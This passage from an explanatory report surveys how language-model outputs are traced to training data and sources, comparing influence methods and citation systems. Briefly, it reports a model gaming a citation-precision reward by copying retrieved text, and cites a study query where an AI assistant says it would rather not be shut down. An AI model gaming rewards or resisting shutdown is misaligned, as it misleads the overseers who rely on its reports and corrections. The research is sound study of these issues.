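To test whether the scores predicted anything, Kowal and colleagues took four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate how malicious the result was. Removal reduced maliciousness on every dataset, and concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Deletion may have worked here but not for Luo and colleagues because the bad examples were concentrated in a small dataset, and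 removing enough of them left little to teach the trait.

Much simpler methods worked almost as well, however. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence and 57 seconds with a filter that measures how strongly each training example activates **v**. In a test that filtered a real dataset of conversations to avoid malice, this simple filter gave the best result. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. The filter failed on some harder cases, such as malice that came from training on wrong answers to math problems, where nothing in the text looks malicious.

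The simple filter finds training examples that resemble the trait, without estimating whether they cause it. This works when the examples that resemble the trait are also the ones that cause it. Concept influence does estimate cause, but only for something a researcher can express as a direction inside the model. It therefore suits traits like malice or flattery better than finding which document supplied a particular fact, such as that Enrique Dawi was Argentine.

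## What training data tracing finds for facts and for reasoning

A model that answers from its weights may be repeating a statement from one training document, or combining what it learned from thousands of documents, none of which contains the answer. Tracing could in principle supply an ordinary citation in the first case, but in the second, even a perfect method would return a long list of texts that each contributed a little. The largest tracing experiments on pretraining data find both patterns, with a clear difference between factual questions and questions that require reasoning.

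### Searching a whole training set for a fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all of a model's training data, whereas most tracing experiments examine a sample. They trained the model, which has 8 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of 365 million passages of English web text. Their tracing method, TrackStar, stored a shortened gradient for each passage, which took 87 terabytes. The queries were 5,415 facts written as unfinished sentences, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", each with its correct ending.

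They scored the retrieved passages for support and for influence. The support score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each fact. A second model finds the highest-ranked passage that states the fact, and the fact's score is 1 divided by that passage's rank. If the first supporting passages for three facts rank first, second and fourth, the mean is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3, or 0.58. A mean of 1 means that every ranking starts with a supporting passage.

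To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct ending rose. They did this separately for each of the ten top-ranked passages and averaged the results.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
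| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (search by similar meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages readers could use to check a fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that changed the model. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even training on sentences already known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

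The influence test somewhat favors TrackStar because the test measures the effect of one training step, which is what a gradient describes. But this can't fully explain TrackStar's result, because a cruder gradient method raised the probability by only 0.04%.

Overdetermination is a more serious problem. If the model has already learned a fact from a thousand passages, one more will change little, so the test probably underestimates the influence of passages that state well-known facts. Chang and colleagues used the test instead of retraining because it takes less compute.

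### Influential passages that don't state the fact

For one query, about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian human rights. The second was a comment on a song with "Addis Ababa" in its title, by the singer Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage is about Shumye, so the model may have had no information about him and guessed the capital of Ethiopia from his first name.

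Other passages reinforce a type of relation. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage was a genealogy entry that doesn't mention his language but gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a person could reasonably infer Dutch. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and gaming for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

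The share of top passages that state a fact depends on how common the fact is. When the two entities in a fact appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Rarer facts had more partial matches. For the most common facts, with over 10,000 joint mentions, the share of passages stating the fact fell again, possibly because the model learned these facts early and their gradients were small by the end of training.

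Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers from the model. Only 7.1% of the top passages supported the wrong answer, and many of those "wrong" answers were correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset listed "comedian". Most of the model's real errors seem to be guesses from partial evidence. Someone looking for the training text behind an error may therefore find no false statement to correct.

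Sindlinger and colleagues also found many sentences that mention only one entity at the top of their rankings. They describe a grammar study by Dai and colleagues that tested whether such indirect evidence matters. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain a grammatical construction worsened a model's handling of that construction more than removing random sentences did.

### What happens when the supporting text is gone

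If partial matches contribute to factual answers, a model should still learn some facts without reading any passage that states them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this with two OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They went back to an early point in each model's training, replaced some documents in the next batch, and trained the model on the edited batch. They then tested it on facts that the model had first learned during the original batch.

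Replacing every document that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity eliminated the learning. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the replaced documents mattered specifically for these facts. However, the second replacement affected 17% to 44% of the batch, compared with at most 4.7% for the first. Earlier batches were also unchanged, so some of the remaining knowledge could have come from statements of the facts in those batches.

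*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object from the Persian training text, and the model still got many of the facts right. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference. This model could also carry facts over from another language, even if no Persian document stated them.

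These experiments also show that the passages keyword search finds can matter a great deal as a group, even if one more step of training on any of them has little effect. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25, a keyword search method, ranked highest for a set of exam-style questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8%. Replacing documents found by a meaning-based search lowered it only to 57.1%.

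Part of keyword search's lead in finding support also comes from the test itself, because a passage that states a fact usually repeats the words of the query. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, consistently replaced correct answers in the training data with wrong ones to break this overlap. Tracing methods then found the source of a fact more reliably than BM25. Removing the examples they identified also changed the model's factual answers the most.

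### What models draw on when they reason

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and linear equations.

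The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they also accepted an answer spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. Even so, they found an answer for only two of the smaller model's questions (7.4% by their count) and none of the larger model's.

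The sample may have contained few such answers, which makes this difference less striking. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of it and found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. They found individual steps for 13 of the 20, but in documents outside the top 500. This is better evidence that the model wasn't retrieving its arithmetic answers, since the steps were in the training data but had little influence.

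The comparison between questions is more convincing. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the other slope questions, which used different numbers. The same held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most pairs of factual questions. Part of the correlation came from the way the answers laid out their steps, but control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

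Many of the shared documents explain a method. One is a JavaScript function that calculates a slope as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents showing how to find a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A model that learns a procedure by combining such documents can apply it to numbers that none of them contain.

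Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their total influence varied less between reasoning questions. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the whole answer. The results suggest that factual answers depend more on whether a few particular documents are in the sample, which fits the earlier argument that rare facts depend on single examples.

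For the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what one might expect. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they say noise could also explain the result. In one extreme case, the top document was unrelated to the question.

The main weakness is that the sample of 5 million documents may have missed the most important ones for reasoning, if those are rare. The scores would then show only what the less important documents have in common. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found are so relevant, and because it would be odd for a model to depend on rare texts for small subtractions and multiplications. They also traced only the pretraining data, although the models that wrote the answers had since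 been trained on instructions as well.

A reader can check (7 − 4) × 7 without a source, but needs sources to check a conclusion that depends on judgment, such as a reading of mixed medical evidence. These experiments didn't test that kind of reasoning.

### Whether larger models rely more on supporting text

More of TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact in question as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. Chang and colleagues conclude that as models improve, the passages that influence an answer are increasingly the ones that support it. If this trend continued, tracing a factual answer in a much larger model might produce something close to a normal citation. Two other results seem to suggest otherwise.

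The figure fell from 55% to 30% between the two Command R models, but the models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The percentages also represent at most 22 and 12 questions.

Sampling makes obscure facts harder to trace. If the full training set had 5 trillion tokens, the sample of 2.5 billion would contain one document in 2,000. A fact stated in 10,000 documents would appear in the sample about five times, while one stated in 1,000 would have about a 60% chance of not appearing. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same facts at every model size and searching the complete corpus, so their study gives better evidence on how model size affects factual answers. However, TrackStar may work better on larger models, which would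 also raise the score.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that larger models draw on text that is more abstractly related to the answer. Working at Anthropic, they traced answers in four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million passages for most of their queries.

In one word problem, Natalia sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about whether the clips on an elevator cable were safety devices. For the largest model, one of the top passages was a calculation of how many friends each of four girls had. In another query, an AI assistant says it would rather not be shut down. The smallest model's top passages included a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing", which shares a phrase with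 the assistant's answer. The largest model's top passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

This is consistent with the TrackStar result, because Grosse and colleagues report that for simple facts, the 100 most influential passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. For example, when the models had to complete "Inflation is often measured using", passages naming the Consumer Price Index were influential in both the smallest and the largest model.

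All three papers can plausibly be read as showing that, as models grow, influence depends less on shared wording and more on shared content. A passage shares content with a fact if it states that fact, and with a word problem if it solves the same kind of problem. In larger models, the passages that influence a factual answer would then be more likely to support it, but those that influence reasoning would still not provide a source to cite.

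Even when the influential text is relevant, no single passage contributes much. An influence score of 1 in Grosse and colleagues' work means one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted for the largest model had a passage scoring that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They infer that the model learned these answers from many passages together. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. But 1% of 10 million passages is 100,000, too many to cite.

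All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 52 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much stronger and learn a lot of their reasoning in later stages of training, which these experiments didn't trace.

### Newer evidence on where reasoning comes from

More recent work supports the idea that models learn procedures from many related texts, and some of it covers those later stages. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of fine-tuning examples, many with long worked solutions. Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics, but programming examples also helped, and hard mathematics problems helped with programming. By contrast, Ruis and colleagues had found shared influence only within a single type of task.

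Kou and colleagues then used their scores to change the training data, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 10% to 20%, which is only about three more correct answers. Accuracy on a larger programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) doesn't use tracing, but describes training models on abstract data generated by a few lines of code before training them on ordinary text. The abstract data contains no facts about the world, yet it improved later performance on language, code and informal mathematics. So at least some of what a model uses to reason can come from data that doesn't support any particular statement.

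*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers added worked reasoning examples in a middle stage of training. Certain opening phrases made the model much better at mathematics problems. The most effective ones also made its internal states more similar to those it produces when reading the worked examples, while no source of ordinary pretraining text showed a comparable increase. Similar internal states don't prove that the examples caused the answer, but the researchers also changed the training data directly. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the middle-stage data and trained the model on 10 billion tokens of it. The nonsense phrase then worked about as well as an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers could therefore trace the phrase's effect to a class of training documents,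 but not to any single document.

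## Systems built to keep provenance while synthesizing

Since 2024, developers have built several systems that could be counterexamples to the trade-off. Some track documents in the context as the model writes. Others deal with knowledge in the weights, either by changing how the model trains or by searching the training data afterwards.

### Choosing the passages before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, made the model settle its citations before it writes anything. Their system has three steps:

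1. The model copies out the passages it wants to use, which can be as short as part of a sentence. Software looks for each passage in the source documents and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, while also reading the sentences it has already written.

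Each sentence cites the passages in its group. If the model chose all four film quotes and put them in one group, the one-sentence answer would automatically cite all four.

Raters compared this method with Gao and colleagues' setup, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used an early version of Gemini. The rated version of this method combined the second and third steps into a single request.

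| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check a text | Fluency (out of 5) | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of several articles, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 | 4.7 | not rated |
| Summaries, passages chosen first | 79.9% | 22 | 4.9 | not rated |
| Answers to questions, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Answers, passages chosen first | 94.4% | 35 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

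On questions, choosing passages first improved support and cut checking time by 41%, but made the answers slightly less helpful. This result is the closest so far to a counterexample for corroboration, although the answers were rarely longer than three sentences. On summaries, checking time fell by more than half, but the share of supported sentences also fell, by 9 percentage points.

The comparison on summaries is a little unfair, because a whole document contains more support than an extract from it. The cited text averaged 844 tokens per sentence with whole documents and 75 with chosen passages. Slobodkin and colleagues found that about 42% of the 109 sentences raters had judged unsupported were partially supported. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in the one next to it.

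These details could slip in because the source documents are still in the model's input while it writes. The system only highlights the chosen passages and cuts each document off after the last highlight. The citations therefore record the passages the system marked for use, but the model can also use the unhighlighted text that remains.

The method also takes more computing because each step is a separate request. The fine-tuned version, built on a 447-million-parameter model, did much worse, with automatic support scores between 45% and 64%.

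### Interfaces that return exact positions

A citation can fail in a more basic way, by misquoting a passage or pointing to one that doesn't exist. Anthropic's Citations feature for developers, launched in January 2025, prevents both errors. Anthropic's *Citations*, the feature's documentation, explains that software first splits each document into sentences, which the model refers to in a fixed format as it writes. Software then turns each reference into the quoted text and its location, given as a range of characters in plain text or of pages in a PDF. The model can't misquote the text because it doesn't write out the quotation itself.

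One claim can have several citations, so the format could handle the film answer. But it returns a list, which, unlike a provenance polynomial, doesn't show whether the passages support the claim together or separately. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text for the model to cite, and could make each block four to eight sentences long, the size that usually worked best in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

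The exact position guarantees that the passage exists, but the passage may not support the claim. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, notes that a model with retrieved documents may still answer from its training data or invent details. Exact positions don't remove that risk, though they make an uncited statement easy to spot. According to the documentation, a prompt that asks for only JSON, a rigid data format, may produce few or no citations. The model can't cite images, or scans without extractable text.

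The feature adds slightly to the input, and developers don't pay for the quoted text as output. Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most custom-built alternatives. One customer, Endex, said that source hallucinations and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. The 15% figure is only the best case, and Endex's figure includes formatting problems, which a fixed format should remove anyway.

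### Rewarding good citations

Khan and Bhuyan found no clear improvement in citation when training rewarded only correct answers. Several newer methods therefore also reward citations, though they differ in what they count as a good citation.

*MCite-RL* (2026), which deals with visual sources, scores the final citation by its overlap with a known correct citation, divided by everything that either citation covers. If the film answer were scored this way, citing only three of the four necessary quotes would get 3/4. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a multi-step question into single facts. The agent gets credit for a fact only if a cited page supports it and it connects to the final answer, so an agent that left out Dawi's nationality would lose credit. *FineRef* (2026) gives a reward of +1 if both the citations and the answer are good enough, and −1 otherwise, so a model gains nothing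 by sacrificing one for the other.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) leaves the judgment to another model, whose instructions are surprisingly lenient. They count a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source, and add that the matching parts should be almost identical. The first rule would accept a sentence with one missing premise, which is the typical failure of synthesized text, and the second favors copying.

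Rewards like these risk encouraging copying. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) note in *DR Tulu* that a model can raise its citation precision by repeating retrieved text word for word. To counter such tricks, they had a second model compare several answers at each training step and write new grading criteria, including penalties for undesirable patterns it found in them. Separate rewards covered citations, searching and formatting.

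The resulting 8-billion-parameter research agent first learned by imitating GPT-5. The reward training then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The biggest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on questions about scientific literature, where the score includes citation precision and coverage. The other three improved by 6 to 15 points. Better citations and better reports therefore seem compatible, but these totals don't isolate the effect of the citation reward. The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours.

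All of these rewards check whether a source supports a statement. *SelfCite* instead rewards citations for their effect on the model:

reward = log *p*(statement | cited text only) − log *p*(statement | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 with the relevant passage in its context and 0.01 without it. Citing that passage has a reward of log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, and citing an irrelevant one has a reward of −4.5. For each statement, the system samples ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement. It can also train the model to prefer the citations with the highest reward.

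Both uses improved ordinary support scores. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. So a measure of contribution helped the model find supporting text, even though it doesn't test whether the text supports the claim. Longer citations may explain part of the gain after training, since their average length grew from 84 to 106 tokens despite a length correction in the training data.

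Overdetermination distorts this reward. If two passages state the same fact and the model cites only one, the other passage keeps the probability at 0.9 and the reward is zero. Citing both earns 4.5, which encourages the model to cite every copy of a repeated fact. If the model already knows the fact from training, every citation earns about zero, so good and bad citations score about the same.

### Training a model to quote from memory

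Knowledge stored in a model's weights doesn't come with a list of source passages to cite. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training models to quote their training text word for word, so that a reader can check the quotes against a trusted source. Their method, Quote-Tuning, samples several answers to each question and scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. It then trains the model to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones of similar length.

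For one version of Llama 2, the score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions from Google searches. On questions from a Reddit forum, which weren't part of the training, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. When a related model continued Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The first model lost 0.7 to 1.6 points on four tests of general ability.

Answers that quoted more were sometimes also more accurate. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James and confused the awards with championships. The retrained model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, "a record six times", and 60.6% of its answer matched Wikipedia.

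However, 25 characters is only about five words, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones. Quoted fragments from different pages can combine into a claim that appears on none of them. The matching software also reports only whether a string occurs in Wikipedia, so finding the page takes another search.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers were about as good as before or slightly better. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because the reference answers to the Google questions come from Wikipedia, so a model that quotes Wikipedia will produce answers more similar to them. On the Reddit questions, similarity to the reference answers fell slightly. Quote-Tuning makes a model's memory easier to check, but it does so by making the answers more extractive, so it isn't a counterexample to the trade-off.

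### Finding exact matches in trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data after the model has answered, without changing the model. Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take too long, so it uses an index called a suffix array.

A suffix is everything from one position in a text to the end. The text "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. The index sorts them alphabetically:

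| Suffix | Starts at word |
| --- | --- |
| cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| mat | 6 |
| on the mat | 4 |
| sat on the mat | 3 |
| the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| the mat | 5 |

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion entries, that takes about 42 steps.

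The same lookup also finds partial matches. Suppose a model writes "the cat sat quietly". This phrase isn't in the text, but alphabetically it belongs between the last two suffixes in the table. The longest match must be with one of these two neighbors, so one lookup is enough to find it. The phrase shares three words with the suffix above and one with the suffix below, so the longest match from this starting point is "the cat sat". OLMoTrace repeats the lookup from every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

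OLMoTrace finds many matches in a typical answer and keeps the ones that are longest and contain the rarest words. The number it keeps is at most 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 matches for an average answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by keyword similarity to the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processor.

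OLMoTrace finds documents that certainly match some of an answer's wording, but they may not be relevant. Liu and colleagues, who built the tool, had an expert rate the documents an earlier version returned for 98 answers, on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. Even a relevant document may not support the answer or have influenced it, and the tool finds no match when an answer paraphrases its source.

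### Renamed variables and broken matches

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well exact matching works after mild rewriting. They took fragments from 100,000 pieces of real code and replaced some of the frequently used names with random strings, much as a programmer might rename variables when reusing code. They then scored each system on how highly it ranked the original, using mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100.

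| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each renamed variable interrupts an exact match. Very short fragments often contain no renamed variable, but a longer fragment matches the original only in short pieces that many other programs share, so the original may not rank first.

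The hybrid search is Gurioli and colleagues' own system. A small model first finds the 100 most similar pieces of code, and a plagiarism detector then ranks them by how many short strings they share with the fragment. These strings don't have to be next to each other, so changing one name has little effect on the match.

The table probably overstates the gap somewhat, because every fragment in the OLMoTrace test went through the renaming step, but only half of those in the hybrid test did. The two components of the hybrid search did about equally well with and without renaming, though, so this difference is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap. The table also doesn't show how OLMoTrace would have ranked the unaltered fragments, so the effect of renaming alone is unclear.

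These fragments came from known programs, but a model can rewrite code much more thoroughly. Gurioli and colleagues deliberately left out heavier rewriting. Once statements change, a fragment may generalize over many programs and so have no single correct source to test for. Their hybrid search tolerates some paraphrase but still assumes one source exists.

### Training a model to name its sources

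Before training a model, a developer can label the data by source and then teach the model to output the labels. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset its own tag, a new word in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example both as an ordinary question and answer and with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, the model adds a source tag to its answer only when a developer includes the marker.

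Two 8-billion-parameter models learned from five datasets covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. They named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions. With finer labels, they could also distinguish 199 invented authors.

It is much less clear whether the tags show which dataset caused an answer. A separate model with 1 billion parameters identified the dataset 98% to 99% of the time from the finished answers alone. It must have recognized their topic or style, and DebugLM could be choosing its tags the same way.

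Mo and colleagues argue against this explanation with a test in which the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset, while the outside methods did far worse. But those methods saw only the letter, whereas DebugLM had also read the question. In another test, both models scored 100% on reworded questions about the invented authors. The paper's example names the author, so recognizing the name would have been enough.

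The multi-source test is the most relevant to synthesis. The models learned separate questions and answers from pairs of texts, each with its own tag, and then had to answer questions that required both texts. Mo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once among the ten. By this standard, the two models succeeded 99.6% and 99.8% of the time.

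That standard is generous because it doesn't penalize wrong tags. The Llama model's success rate fell to 82% when sampling was nearly deterministic. The models answered only 30% and 21% of the questions correctly, so most of the correct tags came with wrong answers. This pattern could mean that a model drew on both sources and combined them badly, or only that it recognized two topics in the question. Developers with access to the model's internals can read the probabilities of all the tags at once instead of sampling.

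After tagging, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, while Qwen's fell by only 1.4 points. Mo and colleagues call this comparable performance, which understates Llama's 6.5-point loss. Some of the loss may come from the additional training rather than the tags, because they compared the tagged models with the originals, which did not have that training.

Adding the tags to a finished model requires retraining it. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources, because they expect tags might interfere with each other or exceed the model's capacity. OLMo was trained on 3.2 billion documents, about 16 million times as many as the 199 authors.

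### Fabricated documents with known origins

Many of these problems come from tests in which the topic reveals the source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to make the source harder to infer from the topic, using 3,537 encyclopedia articles about fictional people, places and concepts. Nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on the articles and then answered questions about them. Since the facts are invented, the models could have learned them only from these articles.

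The benchmark also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that only matches topics will rank them highly. Li and colleagues trained a ranker to tell the two apart, using the model's internal states and the text of the question and answer. The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten:

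| Form of the question | Best ordinary search | Trained ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words replaced by code words | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect or multi-step | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The trained ranker did best in every row, but it found a correct source for fewer than one in five indirect questions. These questions are the closest to synthesis, because the model may have to link several facts to answer them. Some of the misses may be due to the model rather than the ranker, since an answer that doesn't contain the fact has no supporting document to find.

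Answers of a few words don't contain enough information to identify a document, so searches for their source work much better when they include the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, no ordinary search found the source of more than about 4% of plain answers when it used the answer alone. Adding the question raised the best result to 33%.

Li and colleagues state that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that it caused the answer. Unlike most benchmarks, their design establishes that the model learned the fact from one of a document's versions. But the ranker is trained to find the matching document, not to test what would happen without it.

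### Which systems record causes as well as support

| System | Kind of attribution | Granularity | Tolerance of paraphrase | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute first | Corroborative, partly contributive | Passages for each sentence | High | Several requests per answer |
| Anthropic's Citations | Corroborative | Sentences or chosen blocks | High | Slightly more input |
| DR Tulu | Corroborative | Snippets | High | 27,000 GPU hours of training |
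| SelfCite | Contributive, with better support as a result | Sentences | High | Ten candidate citations per statement, or extra training |
| Quote-Tuning | Corroborative | Strings of 25 characters, without a location | None | Up to 1.6 points on general tests |
| OLMoTrace | Neither is certain | Exact phrases and their documents | None | 40 terabytes of storage and access to all training data |
| Hybrid code search | Neither is certain | Pieces of code | Renamed variables | An index of all training code |
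| DebugLM | Contributive in aim | Datasets or authors | High | Tags before training, and up to 6.5 points on MMLU |
| DataDignity's ranker | Corroborative | Documents | Moderate | A ranker trained for each model |

For documents in the context, a system could record both which passages support a claim and which ones caused the model to make it. Attribute-first generation comes close. Its main weakness is that the model can still read the text around the chosen passages, which may influence what it writes. Developers could fix this by giving the model only the chosen passages, much as Hirsch and colleagues replaced a research agent's notes with extracts. A claim could then come only from those passages or from the model's memory. SelfCite's calculation could flag claims that stay just as probable when the cited passages are removed, but this would require two extra probability calculations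 per statement.

When a statement draws on knowledge in a model's weights, none of these systems shows both what supports it and what caused it. DebugLM comes closest to reporting causes, but a tag that names a whole dataset doesn't give the reader a specific document to check. A ranker like DataDignity's could search that dataset for a supporting document, if the tags correctly identify where a fact came from.

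A simple way to test this would be to put an invented medical fact in the dataset about authors and then ask the model about it. If the model names the medical dataset, it is going by the topic, but if it names the dataset about authors, the tag reflects where the model learned the fact.

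## What this means for checking the claims of models

An editor, hospital or regulator deciding whether to rely on a model's statement may want to know several things, and each needs its own kind of attribution.

| Question | Attribution needed | Direct test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a source support this claim? | Corroborative | Read the cited passage |
| Why did the model say this? | Contributive | Change the passages in the context and run the model again |
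| Which training data caused this behavior? | Training data attribution | Retrain without the data, or estimate the effect |

The wrong kind of attribution wastes effort or gives false confidence. Influence scores are of little use to a fact-checker because the most influential training passages often don't state the fact being checked. Accurate citations can't show whether a model used the evidence it retrieved.

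### When a citation hides the real reason

A correct but unfaithful citation is often harmless, as when a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites a page that names Germany's capital.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends drug A over drug B and cites a trial in which A did better. The trial is real and supports the claim. But the assistant recommends A because most of its training text favors A, and it would have done so whatever the retrieved trials had found. The next month, the hospital adds a larger trial to the assistant's sources, showing that A is dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The assistant keeps recommending A for those patients with the same accurate citation, and a doctor who checks the citation finds nothing wrong.

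Legal answers carry the same risk. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, many verdicts stayed the same when a change of authority should have reversed them.

Before relying on the assistant, the hospital could test for this by reversing the trial results in a few hundred questions and counting how often the recommendation changes to match. A clinician would have to choose cases where the altered trial should determine the recommendation, because in other cases the remaining evidence can justify an unchanged one.

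### How often readers open citations

A citation protects readers only if somebody opens it, and several recent studies measured how often people do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults, including 12,593 Google searches in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from Asta, a research assistant that writes reports with citations.

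The other three were experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with a chatbot's help and had to cite at least four of its sources.

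| Study | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Visits with a click on a link in the AI summary | 1% |
| Haddad and colleagues | Reports with a click through to a paper | 3.8% to 5.5%, depending on report quality |
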